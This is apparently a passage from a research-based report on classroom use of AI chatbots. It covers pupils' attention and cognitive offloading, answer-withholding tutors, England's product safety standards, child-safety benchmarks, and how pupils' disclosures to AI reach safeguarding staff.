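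Help from the models improved the answers. Of the problems where the models stepped in, 25.5% went from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong. But having that help to refer to made no reliable difference when the simulated pupil then tried a related problem.

That last result is weak evidence about children, because the pupils were models too. Models don't get bored or embarrassed, and seeing an earlier exchange is a poor substitute for learning from it. The people in the comparison may not have been teachers. The test is better evidence about the helping models, which stepped in before they had seen enough to know whether anyone needed help. They stepped in on fewer than 3% of the problems the pupil had solved when the researchers showed them the whole attempt and whether the answer was right, but nobody has that information in advance in a lesson.

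How much a model helps seems easier to improve than when it steps in. In *When Help is Unhelpful* (2026), Zhang, Ross and colleagues used transcripts of real maths tutoring with American children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked moments that called for support and others that called for more challenge, such as asking a pupil to explain a correct answer. Seven models then continued the sessions from 520 of these moments, with another model playing the child.

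When the models' only instruction was to use what they knew about great tutoring, they usually helped too much. Claude Opus 4.8 offered a suitable challenge in 21% of the moments that called for one, and GPT-5.5 in 5%. With a prompt that explained the choice between support and challenge, the figures rose to 83% and 53%. That prompt described much of what the researchers were scoring, which gave the models a considerable advantage. Companies have since released stronger models, but the improvement was large enough to give teachers a good reason to explain this choice in a classroom chatbot's prompt.

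Human tutors also give too much help. Those in the transcripts set a suitable challenge in only 18% of the same moments, though this isn't a fair measure of human tutoring, since the researchers had asked the teachers to look for moments that had gone badly, and the tutors were volunteers and college students.

An AI could also call the teacher when a pupil needs help, instead of giving the help itself. Dibane (2026), in *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, says one of the teacher's duties with a tutoring system is to step in when the automated pathway stalls. The software could report a stall whenever a pupil has used several hints and still gets the step wrong. This would suit the struggling pupils in *Who to Help?*, who asked the software for hints and whose teacher may not have seen their difficulty.

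Such a rule needs only data that most pupils are willing to share. In the survey by Li and colleagues, about three-quarters of pupils would let an AI tutor use their problem-solving steps and common mistakes, but only 35% would let it track whether they were paying attention.

### Three pupils in one lesson

Suppose three twelve-year-olds are using a chatbot to work out why summer is warmer than winter. One boy hasn't typed anything for four minutes. He is drawing the Earth on scrap paper, trying to decide which way it tilts.

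After two minutes, software like MATHia would have classed him as idle. If the pattern from the maths lessons holds, he is the most likely of the three to get a visit from the teacher, although he needs one least. Asking whether he is all right would interrupt the best thinking in the room. But the teacher can't know this from the log, where a pupil who has given up looks the same. It would be sensible for the teacher to walk past and look at his drawing without stopping.

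One pupil believes that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. The chatbot has twice explained that distance doesn't cause the seasons, and each time she has asked about distance again in different words. Her return to the same idea is a sign of trouble, but a teacher could miss it because she is sending so many messages that she seems to be working well.

She needs help soon, specifically with the content. The teacher could ask her what season it is in Australia in January, because if distance from the sun were the cause, the whole world would have summer at once. The teacher can leave as soon as the pupil starts looking for another explanation, and come back a few minutes later to hear it.

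The third pupil is copying long, accurate answers about sunlight and angles from ChatGPT in another tab. He is never idle and never makes a mistake, so the teacher sees no reason to stop, either on his screen or in his face.

The Korean study suggests that good writing produced with help can hide a pupil's difficulty writing alone. In the group with the lowest marks, 86% of the sentences that pupils built with WriteAid were grammatical. Two or three weeks later, writing without help, these pupils correctly reproduced only 14% of them, against 66% in the top group. The comparison between groups is partly circular, because the researchers had sorted pupils by their marks on that unaided essay. Pupils may also have chosen to write different sentences. Even so, a teacher who had read only the first drafts would have had little reason to worry about the weakest writers.

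To check on the third pupil without accusing him of anything, the teacher could ask him to close the laptop and show with a lamp and a ball why summer is warmer. This takes about a minute. If he can, he has had useful practice. If he can't, the teacher can give him a smaller question to answer in his own words.

The difficulty is that nothing prompts the teacher to visit this pupil's desk. Jin and colleagues suggest that dashboards should list the pupils whom the teacher hasn't visited recently, and this pupil would probably be near the top.

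## Keeping pupils' attention on the task

A boy who copies answers about the seasons from ChatGPT can look like one of the most attentive pupils in the room. A definition of attention that doesn't distinguish him from a pupil who is learning is little use to a teacher in a lesson with AI.

### Four states that look alike

Pupils in a geography class might all be asking a chatbot why rivers flood after heavy rain. From the front of the room, four of them would look much the same, sitting quietly with their heads down and their laptops open.

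One girl is *working on the task*. She has guessed that the ground can't soak up any more water and wants to know if a car park would have the same effect. The boy beside her is *off the task*, meaning that he is playing with the AI or chatting about something else. He got it to talk like a pirate and is now chatting with it about sharks. A third pupil is *idle*, meaning that the software records no activity from him, though he may be thinking hard. The fourth pupil is engaged in *cognitive offloading*. She has typed in the worksheet question word for word and is copying out the AI's good paragraph about saturated soil.

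That paragraph is entirely about floods, so software that checks only the topic would count her as on task. But the worksheet was meant to make her work out an explanation, and the chatbot has done that for her. Judging whether a pupil is on task therefore means checking both the topic and whether the pupil is doing the thinking.

| State | Is it about the task? | Who is doing the thinking? |
|---|---|---|
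| Working on the task | Yes | The pupil |
| Off the task | No | Perhaps the pupil, but about sharks |
| Idle | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cognitive offloading | Yes | The AI |

The test for thinking is harder to apply because it depends on the lesson's purpose. Asking the AI to correct spelling is harmless in the flood lesson but is offloading in a spelling lesson. Offloading is also harder to notice. A teacher tends to go over to an idle pupil, but a pupil who is copying appears to be working hard.

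### What pupils say to the AI

Studies of chat logs suggest that pupils spend a modest share of supervised lessons playing with the AI. How often they ask it for answers varies much more.

For *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) recorded 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 as they programmed in Scratch, where children build programs by snapping blocks together. For 45 minutes, the pupils spoke to Google's Gemini, which could see their screens and had instructions not to reveal the solution. Two of the researchers classified about a fifth of the material together, and one of them, who was also the pupils' teacher, classified the rest.

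Of the 1,394 remarks that pupils deliberately addressed to the AI, 178 (13%) were small talk. A quarter of these were greetings. The others included 14 insults, some singing and the question "Do you have a father?" Only 12 remarks, about 1% of those concerning the task, asked for a complete solution.

Both figures are probably too favourable. The pupils came in groups of six, each pupil had a headset, and a teacher attended only to their group. The researchers also excluded a 24th pupil, whose entire session was off task. About 100 of the remarks were versions of "What comes next?", and a pupil who asks that after every block can get the whole solution without ever requesting it.

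*GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education* (2025), an earlier study of voice tutoring in programming with pupils aged 14 and 15, had similar results. Of 403 deliberate remarks, 18.9% were small talk, typically a greeting or a check that the microphone worked, and no pupil asked for a full solution.

Pupils who type seem more likely to ask for answers. Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2025), in *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, followed 18 pupils at a Dutch high school who had a chatbot beside their programming exercises. The researchers sorted messages into those seeking understanding, those seeking solutions and the rest. In the first six weeks, 19.2% of messages were exercise questions copied straight in, although the chatbot was instructed to avoid giving solutions. Part of the difference may be that pasting a question takes a second, whereas the German pupils had their tasks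 on paper and would have had to read them out.

University students can end up using chatbots almost entirely to get answers. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) found answer-seeking rates of 92.0% with an open chatbot and 66.5% with chatbots designed to hold back answers. Those students were mostly working without a teacher in the room, so the figures are a poor guide to a lesson for twelve-year-olds, but pupils may behave similarly when doing homework.

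It is less clear how often pupils test the AI's limits, partly because researchers don't count it consistently. Contractor and Reyes, for example, put off-topic chat and experiments with the tool in the same leftover category. Testing can also range from curiosity to cruelty. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), children began by quizzing an AI toy to see how clever it was, and some ended up joking about punishing it or throwing it away. But when 76 children aged 7 to 9 designed and questioned their own toys in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), testing the AI was the task. Whether a question like "Are you real?" is a distraction may therefore depend on whether the lesson is about maths or AI.

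For *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), researchers showed pupils how a language model had classified their talk in class. The pupils mostly agreed with it, but one girl objected to three "off-task" labels because she had been talking about her experience of learning maths. A teacher would probably want to hear a complaint about maths, even though it isn't work.

### What the AI, the teacher and the school can each do

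When a pupil strays from the task to talk about sharks, the AI can refuse to discuss them, but that leaves him with nothing to do. It can instead redirect him, perhaps by asking whether a flood could carry a shark up a river, which gives him a way back to the task. Both responses address only the topic. To get the pupil thinking, the AI can require him to offer a guess before it helps. A teacher can write all three guardrails into the prompt and specify when the AI should stop asking questions.

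An AI can keep pupils' attention on the right thing only if it judges their work correctly. In the German lessons, Gemini missed the mistake in 61.5% of the 603 replies where there was one to discuss. When one child reported that the program hadn't worked at all, Gemini replied, "Wonderful! Now we have programmed the square," which gave the child a good reason to stop concentrating. The model dates from late 2025, and newer ones are probably better at reading a screen.

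The teacher can split half an hour with a chatbot into three ten-minute rounds. In each round, pupils write down a guess, question the AI in pairs, then put their screens down and explain the answer to each other. Short rounds limit how far pupils can drift from the task. Pairs have to agree aloud on what to ask, so the teacher can overhear some of their thinking. Explaining without screens is the most useful part, because a pupil who has only copied the answer will have little to say.

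Pair and group work needn't lead to much off-task talk. In *Analyzing Middle School Students' Dialogue and Behaviors during Collaborative AI Chatbot Development* (2026), pupils built chatbots together, and 5.48% of their 32,976 coded pieces of dialogue were off task. Teachers who tried a programming chatbot for *Exploring Teacher-Chatbot Interaction and Affect in Block-Based Programming* (2026) suggested, among other things, teaching the basics before introducing the chatbot and giving each activity a single learning objective. These routines are sensible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from ordinary teaching, not from trials with chatbots.

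The school can limit how long pupils use the AI. This is the bluntest method because it stops the girl with the car park and the boy with the sharks at the same time.

### Withholding answers in Turkish maths lessons

The best-known test of an AI that withholds answers took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11, aged roughly 14 to 17. They assigned each of about fifty classes to one of three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions.

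In every session, the teacher reviewed a topic on the board, pupils practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books, laptops or AI. The groups differed only in how they practised. One had books and notes. Another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, which was given the current problem and instructions to act as a tutor. The third used the same model with a longer prompt that contained the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes and how to respond to them, and an instruction to give hints without giving the answer.

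The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of the group with books and notes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with teachers' hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those with the hints did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores were not significantly different.

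A teacher and another member of staff attended every session with AI to make sure that pupils didn't open other applications. The pupils asked about the right problems, but the group with the ordinary chatbot still learned less. That group's most common message was "What is the answer?" This result seriously weakens the argument that a teacher's oversight makes AI acceptable, at least if oversight means keeping pupils on the right website.

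Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main trouble was pupils using the chatbot as a crutch, rather than the chatbot's mistakes. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers put that question to it repeatedly, but pupils' exam scores weren't reliably worse on the kinds of problem where it made more mistakes. If the researchers are right, today's far more accurate models won't remove the harm, and may make copying more tempting.

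The trial can't show which part of the longer prompt protected pupils, because it tested the correct solutions, the teachers' notes and the ban on giving answers together. Pupils whose chatbot used this prompt more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than they would have from a textbook. They still believed they had done better in the exam, and pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had done worse. Pupils' own opinions therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether the AI is helping them.

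Later studies also show that a chatbot that asks questions makes pupils do more, but their evidence on learning is less clear. Su, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots*, had 48 girls aged 11 to 14 in Hong Kong solve one science problem with a questioning chatbot and another with an ordinary one, both running on the same model. The girls made about 21 contributions each with the questioning chatbot and 12 with the ordinary one, where they often pasted in the task. Their solutions scored 3.3 out of 6 with the questioning chatbot and 2.9 with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The girls wrote these solutions with the chatbot in front of them and some may have copied, so the scores can't show what they could have done alone.

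The Sierra Leone trial of Gemini's Guided Learning can't show how it compares with an ordinary chatbot, because none of its classes used one. Concern about offloading has spread to the companies that sell AI. Microsoft's evidence review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), acknowledges that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT can harm critical thinking when pupils use them without scaffolding or other guardrails.

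### What the English standards require

England's product safety standards call for suppliers to build in much of what the Turkish hint chatbot did. Bridget Phillipson explained why in her *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, saying that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort before getting help. Some pupils had reached a similar view. Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) reports that those consulted about AI in education had raised the idea of a "schools mode", which the new rules reflect.

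Under *Generative AI*, a product for pupils should by default:

- start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually;
- ask for the pupil's own input first, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt";
- create friction, or require a teacher's approval, before a pupil can switch from coaching to a mode where full solutions are easier to get;
- track and report offloading, including clicks on buttons that reveal a solution or offer to complete the work.

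Exceptions are for specific cases, such as reviewing what pupils already know.

Much depends on what counts as "genuine". Software can easily reject "idk", but "because of the rain" might be a ten-year-old's best effort or a fourteen-year-old's way of passing the check. Pupils will soon learn the shortest sentence that works. Requiring "friction" is also far weaker than requiring approval, since an "Are you sure?" button might be enough. But approving each pupil individually could mean thirty interruptions in a lesson. The practical compromise is probably for the teacher to open the other mode to the whole class at a planned moment.

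The standards also call for default time limits. Products should suggest breaks, and when a pupil reaches a hard limit, the session should end and stay blocked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Pupils can't bypass the limit, but a teacher can override it with a recorded reason. The clause doesn't set a number of minutes.

It makes sense for a teacher to override the time limit when the screen locks while a pupil is halfway through a good argument about flood defences. But if the limit is too short for the lesson, the teacher may record the same reason for everybody. That takes time, and the school learns nothing about individual pupils from it, though it might at least learn that the limit needs changing. A limit also doesn't control how pupils use the time it allows, so a pupil could spend twenty minutes copying and still be within the limit.

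Schools Week describes the standards as non-statutory, so for now a school has to ask whether a product meets them.

### Preschool children and groups

Rules about hints and modes do little to help a four-year-old who can't read. Attention at that age probably depends much more on the adult, and a survey of Chinese kindergartens offers some support for this.

*Generative AI-Assisted Preschool Instruction and Children's Creative Learning Engagement* (Guo and Gao, 2026) analysed questionnaires from 486 teachers at 52 kindergartens who had all used generative AI in the previous semester. The teachers described how they used it and how well they interacted with children. Each also rated one randomly chosen child's motivation and "creative learning engagement", which covered sustained attention, new ideas and enjoyment.

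The researchers distinguished interactive use, such as making up a story with the AI and the children, from passive use, where AI-generated content replaced contact with the teacher. Passive use was associated with lower motivation and lower engagement. The indirect association between passive use and engagement, through motivation, was weaker among teachers who reported better interaction with children. It was −0.16 for teachers who reported poor interaction by the sample's standards, and −0.05 for those who reported good interaction, which was not statistically significant.

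That fits the idea that a warm, attentive teacher can make up for some passive screen time, but the study can't show cause. It surveyed everyone once, the same teacher supplied every rating, and nobody observed the children. A teacher might put on an AI-generated story because a child is restless, or might rate both their own teaching and the child generously. The results suggest that teachers who use AI in place of themselves also tend to report less engaged children.

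Some teachers would like the AI to remind older pupils to stay on task when they work in groups. In *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration*, Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) introduced 33 teachers to Phoenix, a voice agent that joins a group's conversation as a fellow member. In groups of three, the teachers discussed their favourite fruit with it and ranked supplies for surviving a shipwreck. Twenty-two then completed surveys and eleven joined focus groups, but no pupils took part in the study.

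The teachers imagined Phoenix giving hints while they were busy elsewhere and reminding groups that had drifted off task. But they could also imagine it distracting pupils. One expected pupils to play with Phoenix instead of doing the activity, and later to find it irritating. The same teacher said its failure to recognise jokes would encourage silliness, which middle-school pupils already have "dialed up to 11". Several teachers disliked its interruptions.

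One teacher also feared that pupils would rely on Phoenix too much and think less critically. The teachers' own behaviour makes that worry more credible. They said they wanted control over Phoenix, yet some asked it to settle disagreements and changed their rankings to match its answers. Others whispered so that it wouldn't hear them. Adults on a training course did both within an hour, so thirteen-year-olds probably will too.

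### Whether enforced attention teaches self-control

A more basic objection, which applies even to software that works perfectly, is that schools are training pupils to work well only under restraint. A pupil whose chatbot withholds answers and whose screen locks on time hasn't chosen to concentrate. That evening, the same pupil can open an ordinary chatbot that gives answers outright and has no time limit, and will have had no practice in resisting it.

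The usual reply is that restrictions can be scaffolding. Beginners can't choose well between a hint and an answer until they have worked from hints, and a rule gives them that experience. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, found support for this. Its AI couldn't give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The study concludes that such a design can help students regulate their own learning.

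Halfway through the course, the Dutch pupils discussed in class the difference between asking the chatbot in order to understand and asking it for a solution. Each pupil then reviewed their own messages with a researcher. The proportion of messages asking for a solution fell significantly afterwards, even though the chatbot's rules had stayed the same.

Their average exam mark rose only from 7.28 to 7.56 out of 10, which could be due to chance. One pupil, whom the researchers call Sam, went from mostly seeking solutions to mostly seeking understanding, but his mark fell from 5.5 to 4.4. His better habits couldn't make up for what he had missed earlier. The study had only 18 pupils and no random assignment, but it suggests that pupils can be taught self-control with AI and that self-control alone isn't enough.

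The reply works only if somebody eventually takes the scaffolding away. The English standards describe when a product should release an answer within a problem, but they don't cover relaxing the rules over a term as a pupil becomes more responsible. The Turkish exam doesn't show how pupils use AI once the restrictions are lifted, because they sat it without any AI. A better test would give pupils an answer-withholding chatbot for several months, then an ordinary one, and compare their requests to the ordinary one with those of pupils who never had the restrictions.

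A teacher can try a rough version of this with one class. Near the end of the flood unit, the teacher approves the mode that gives full solutions, tells pupils why, and later reads a sample of their messages. If most pupils pasted in the worksheet, the teacher can bring back the hints the following week.

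## Sensitive topics: what pupils tell an AI and how it reaches an adult

A guardrail that steers every off-task message back to the lesson works well when a pupil chats to a science chatbot about sharks. But the same guardrail would answer the girl in the Moon lesson, who typed that she didn't want to go home tonight, with a question about the phases of the Moon.

Relying on teachers works only if a pupil's message to an AI reaches a person who can act on it. Software has to detect the message and pass it on, usually where the teacher can't see it happen, and somebody has to decide whether the message is serious or merely private.

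### Three kinds of sensitive message

A pupil makes a *disclosure* when they reveal something personal that may call for an adult's help, such as abuse, self-harm or distress. In an English school, the teacher must then listen, not promise to keep it secret, and promptly tell the safeguarding lead. The same applies if the pupil told an AI. In its training for school staff, *Module 3 Developing the safe use of AI in education*, the Department for Education tells them to follow the statutory guidance and their school's procedures for any safeguarding concern, whether or not it involves AI.

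An *embarrassing question* is one that a pupil wants answered but doesn't want to ask an adult, such as whether it is normal to wet the bed at eleven. The teacher owes this pupil a correct answer and some privacy. A teacher who reports every such question to senior staff will soon stop hearing them.

A *painful lesson subject*, such as genocide, sex education or death, is different because the teacher chose it and the pupils haven't revealed anything. The teacher owes them accurate material, some warning, a way to leave the room, and time to talk afterwards.

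It is hard to reliably distinguish curiosity from a need for help. Bed-wetting at eleven is usually not a sign of anything else, but if it starts suddenly, it can mean that something is badly wrong. A class learning about death may include a boy whose father died recently. Software that handles all these messages in the same way will either report children who are only curious or give general information to a child who needs help.

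### How many pupils confide in AI

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports on surveys that the Center for Democracy & Technology ran between June and August 2025. The surveys covered 1,030 American pupils in grades 9 to 12 (aged roughly 14 to 18), 806 teachers and 1,018 parents. Forty-two percent of the pupils said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support in the past school year.

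That autumn, the Pew Research Center surveyed American 13- to 17-year-olds about their own use, and only 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The two figures may be closer than they look, because including "or a friend" in a question can greatly increase the share who say yes. If 12% of pupils do something, and each pupil answers for herself and three friends, about 40% can truthfully say yes (1 − 0.88⁴). This assumes that friends tell each other and that their habits are unrelated, and neither is quite true.

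Newer surveys include younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, surveyed in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 37% (about a third of all the children surveyed) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 57% (about half of all the children) had asked it about their health or body. If they had a question about their health or body, 73% would go to an adult first and 12% to a chatbot. Among daily AI users, the figures were 52% and 27%.

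NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a larger survey of 5,500 pupils by the JED Foundation, an American mental health group. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That description covers some ordinary worries that no safeguarding lead needs to hear about. For example, Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he was so scared of a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

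None of these surveys counts disclosures made in lessons, but some personal conversations with AI take place on school technology. Among pupils who talk to AI for personal reasons, 31% told the Center for Democracy & Technology that they used a device, tool or software from their school.

### Whether AI draws pupils away from their teachers

Half of the pupils in the same survey agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. The share was 56% among those who reported many uses of AI in their classes and 46% among those who reported few or none. And 38% would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something.

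Oddly, 46% of the pupils who had seen little or no AI in class agreed that it made them feel less connected to their teacher. Some were probably giving an opinion about AI in general. Pupils could only agree or disagree with the statement, so their answers can't show how many feel closer.

AI could still plausibly create distance between pupils and teachers. Beck Tench, a researcher at Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving, says in ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026) that teachers no longer get the questions pupils would normally ask them, because those questions go to chatbots. The teacher in the Korean writing lessons noticed the same thing. A pupil who stays behind to ask about fractions sometimes has something else to say, and she may lose the chance to say it if she asks a chatbot instead.

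Surveys are even weaker evidence on whether AI makes pupils unhappy. In Common Sense Media's data, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used it less than once a month or never. The JED Foundation found that pupils who turned to AI when distressed reported more suicidal thoughts and attempts. Lonely children may look for company in a chatbot, time with the chatbot may replace time with friends, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A survey that asks everyone once can't separate these explanations, as Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest that the influence may run both ways.

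### What models reply to children

Chat logs record what pupils typed, so they don't depend, as surveys do, on what pupils are willing to admit. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), a paper from Singapore's government technology agency, examined 282 messages from one science class and 26,525 from a teaching chatbot that several teachers used. Pupils asked what sex was, how to kiss and how to build a bomb, and some swore at the chatbot. One wrote, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?"

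The researchers also interviewed two primary teachers who had tried a chatbot in science. One thought that pupils asked it things they might never ask an adult because "they feel very safe". The same teacher saw far more unsuitable questions when pupils worked alone than in groups, where classmates would alert the teacher. But group work also discourages pupils from disclosing private worries, since hardly any would type the message about their mum with two classmates watching.

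Both teachers said that checking every pupil's chats by hand was not feasible, so much depends on how the model replies. Khoo and colleagues wrote 299 questions that a child might ask about danger, sex, swearing, hatred, self-harm, and drugs or alcohol, and tested six models on them under four versions of a teacher's prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Lowest refusal rate among the models | Highest |
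|---|---|---|
| You are a teaching assistant for children | 4.3% | 29.4% |
| You help 12-year-olds with maths, step by step, without giving the answer | 17.1% | 70.6% |
| The same, plus a ban on answering anything irrelevant | 22.4% | 97.0% |
| The same again, plus a reminder to be safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old | 19.1% | 89.3% |

The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the scores are out of date, but all six models refused *less* often after the reminder about safety. A reply passed only if it declined to answer or sent the child to somebody better qualified. The replies may therefore have become less careful, or they may have become careful answers suited to a 12-year-old, which the test counted as failures.

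MinorBench counts a refusal as a success, which is reasonable for a question about bombs but poor for one about bed-wetting, and worse for a disclosure. Chatbots scored best when they were banned from giving irrelevant answers. A maths chatbot that obeyed this ban would tell the child whose mum said "mistake" that it could only discuss maths, and MinorBench would count that reply as a success.

Researchers have since built other tests. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) covered ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17 separately and found serious gaps in leading models. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) scored the quality of replies to 7- to 11-year-olds from 1 to 5, rather than only checking for refusals. Scores rose by between 8.6% and 46.8% when the wording hinted that a child was speaking, and by a further 9.9% to 30.4% when the prompt gave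 the child's age. So a teacher can probably get better replies by adding "the pupils are eight" to a prompt. In long simulated conversations, though, quality fell by up to 0.96 points.

*CAREBench* (2026) accepts a reply that refuses, calms the situation or redirects the child, if it recognises the risk. Even so, every frontier model tested had consequential gaps. Many of the failures that worry its designers begin with messages that contain nothing explicitly forbidden, and a child in trouble is likely to write this way.

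These tests all assess the model's reply, so a model could get full marks on every one without any adult learning that the child had written.

### One message in a science lesson

Suppose a class of twelve-year-olds is using a chatbot to study food webs, and one girl types, "nobody would notice if I was gone". England's product safety standards, *Generative AI*, cover most of what should happen next.

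The chatbot's questions should stick to the task and not draw out pupils' personal feelings. For example, it shouldn't open a lesson on food webs with "How are you today, really?" It also shouldn't tell pupils that they can trust it or that no one else will understand.

Next, the product should detect the message. A simple list of keywords would miss it because the girl hasn't used a word like "suicide". The standards call for products to detect negative emotion and phrases that suggest isolation, along with patterns such as bursts of use at night or repeated refusals to end a session.

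But perhaps the teacher asked everybody to write as an animal in the food web, and the girl is writing as an earthworm. In that case, "nobody would notice if I was gone" is a good opening for a piece about soil. The software can't distinguish the two cases without the earlier conversation, and even that may not be enough, since an unhappy child might find some things easier to say in a character's voice.

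The reply should always direct her to human help, and its language should be "non-validating and non-pathologising". Presumably this means the chatbot should neither agree that nobody would notice nor tell her she is depressed. It might write, "This is important, and a person should hear it. Your teacher is in the room, or you can ring Childline on 0800 1111." Read strictly, "non-validating" might even rule out "that sounds hard", which most kind adults would say first.

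The product should alert the safeguarding lead. The school has to enter the lead's contact details during set-up, and the supplier has to confirm them before the product goes live. High-risk alerts must arrive "within an agreed timescale". The standards don't set the time, so a school could agree to one minute or one day.

The class teacher, though the nearest adult, may be one of the last to find out, because the regular reports for teachers leave out what pupils typed. One clause calls for "local supervisors" to be alerted to disclosures, but the standards don't define the term, so a school could decide that it includes the class teacher. Otherwise, the teacher learns of the message when the lead chooses to pass it on.

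Privacy is a good reason for this arrangement, and so is the possibility that the disclosure is about the teacher. Still, a lead who reads the alert at 10:20 needs to know where the girl is then. The lead can ring the classroom and ask the teacher to keep her in sight without repeating what she wrote.

The worst outcome is that nobody reads the alert sent after the girl wrote that nobody would notice. The lead may be teaching, ill, or asleep if the girl is doing homework at eleven at night. The clauses on alerts don't require anyone to acknowledge an alert, and they don't provide for a second recipient if the lead doesn't respond. England's statutory guidance expects the lead or a deputy to be available during school hours in term time, so each school decides how to cover evenings and holidays.

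Schools have some duties that could prevent this. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), a guide from an online safety charity, the statutory guidance in force since September requires schools to review their filtering and monitoring at least once a year. A named senior leader must carry out the review with the safeguarding lead and IT staff. Staff training must also cover how to escalate a concern. But a yearly review could leave a dead email address in place for most of a year. A better check, which would take minutes, would be to type an invented disclosure into the chatbot each half-term and time how long a person takes to respond.

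The standards also cover problems that develop gradually and may never show up in a single alarming message. Products should notify the lead of repeated disclosures or other patterns that suggest emotional dependence, and should monitor for signs such as repeated greetings and reluctance to end the conversation.

None of this applies if she types the same words into a general chatbot on her own phone. Heavy restrictions at school can push pupils onto their own devices. Common Sense Media reports that nearly half of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork have had a tool blocked on a school network or device, and that most of them switched to a personal device.

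### The arithmetic of false alarms

Imagine a school where 1,000 pupils each send a chatbot five messages a day. In 20 school days they send 100,000. Suppose that 5 of these are real disclosures, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

> real alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
>
> false alerts: 99,995 × 0.001 ≈ 100

The safeguarding lead gets about five alerts a day, but only about one a week is real. The detector is right about 99.9% of harmless messages, but there are so many of them that 96% of its alerts are false. By the third week, the lead may be skimming the alerts.

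Catching every disclosure would barely change this, because only 5 of 105 alerts would be real. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.01% would help far more, leaving about 10 false alerts and making nearly a third of all alerts real. But the easiest way to cut false alerts is to make the detector less sensitive, and it may then miss the girl who never mentions suicide.

Figures are scarce because companies seldom publish them. The best-known come from the Associated Press, which reported in August 2025 on records from schools in Lawrence, Kansas. Those schools used Gaggle, software that scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts. In ten months it flagged more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

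So more than a third of the alerts were useful, a far higher share than in the hypothetical school. But the comparison makes the software look better than it is, because Gaggle's staff review what the program flags before they alert a school, and the incidents include bullying, nudity and violence as well as distress. The records also can't show how many disclosures the system missed.

Educators told the Associated Press that the technology had saved lives. That may well be true, but it is hard to prove in any one case because nobody knows what the pupil would have done otherwise. The harm is easier to document. A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke in a chat with friends, the software flagged it, and she spent the night in a cell, according to her mother. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those pupils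 may have badly needed hospital care, but the total doesn't show how many.

Most American schools use monitoring of this kind. In the surveys that Laird and colleagues report, 89% of teachers said their school tracked pupils' online activity, but only half of parents knew of it at their child's school. Where schools monitored pupils, 29% of teachers said the tracking extended to pupils' own devices. Pupils described adults contacting someone out of concern for their mental health, which is the software's purpose. They also described pupils getting into trouble over what the software found or how they reacted when an adult confronted them, and police contacting some pupils. Respondents were reporting on themselves or anyone they knew of, so these accounts show that such things happen but give only a rough idea of how often.

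### A first listener or a substitute for one

Supporters of letting pupils confide in AI point first to children who tell nobody about their problems. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026) cites a survey in which about one in eight young people with mental health struggles had discussed such concerns with generative AI. Those who faced barriers to care were the most likely to do so. KRDO, an American broadcaster, describes a study by the Rithm Project, which identified a group it calls "Private Processors", young people who use AI because they feel they can't take problems to those around them. One participant, aged 24, had gone back to AI after realising that people were tired of hearing about the same problem. Without a chatbot, a young person in that position may tell nobody, and a chatbot that suggests telling the school nurse might lead them to do so.

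The evidence is weakest on this last step, because the surveys don't measure how many pupils go on to tell an adult what they told a chatbot. Common Sense Media found that only 33% of children who had seen something from a chatbot that they felt wasn't OK for their age told a trusted adult. Admitting that you are unhappy is probably harder than reporting a bad answer.

Critics fear that chatbots replace conversations with adults. Phillipson, in her *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, said that AI that mimics human social cues can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children. There is some sign of that trust, as a quarter of children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

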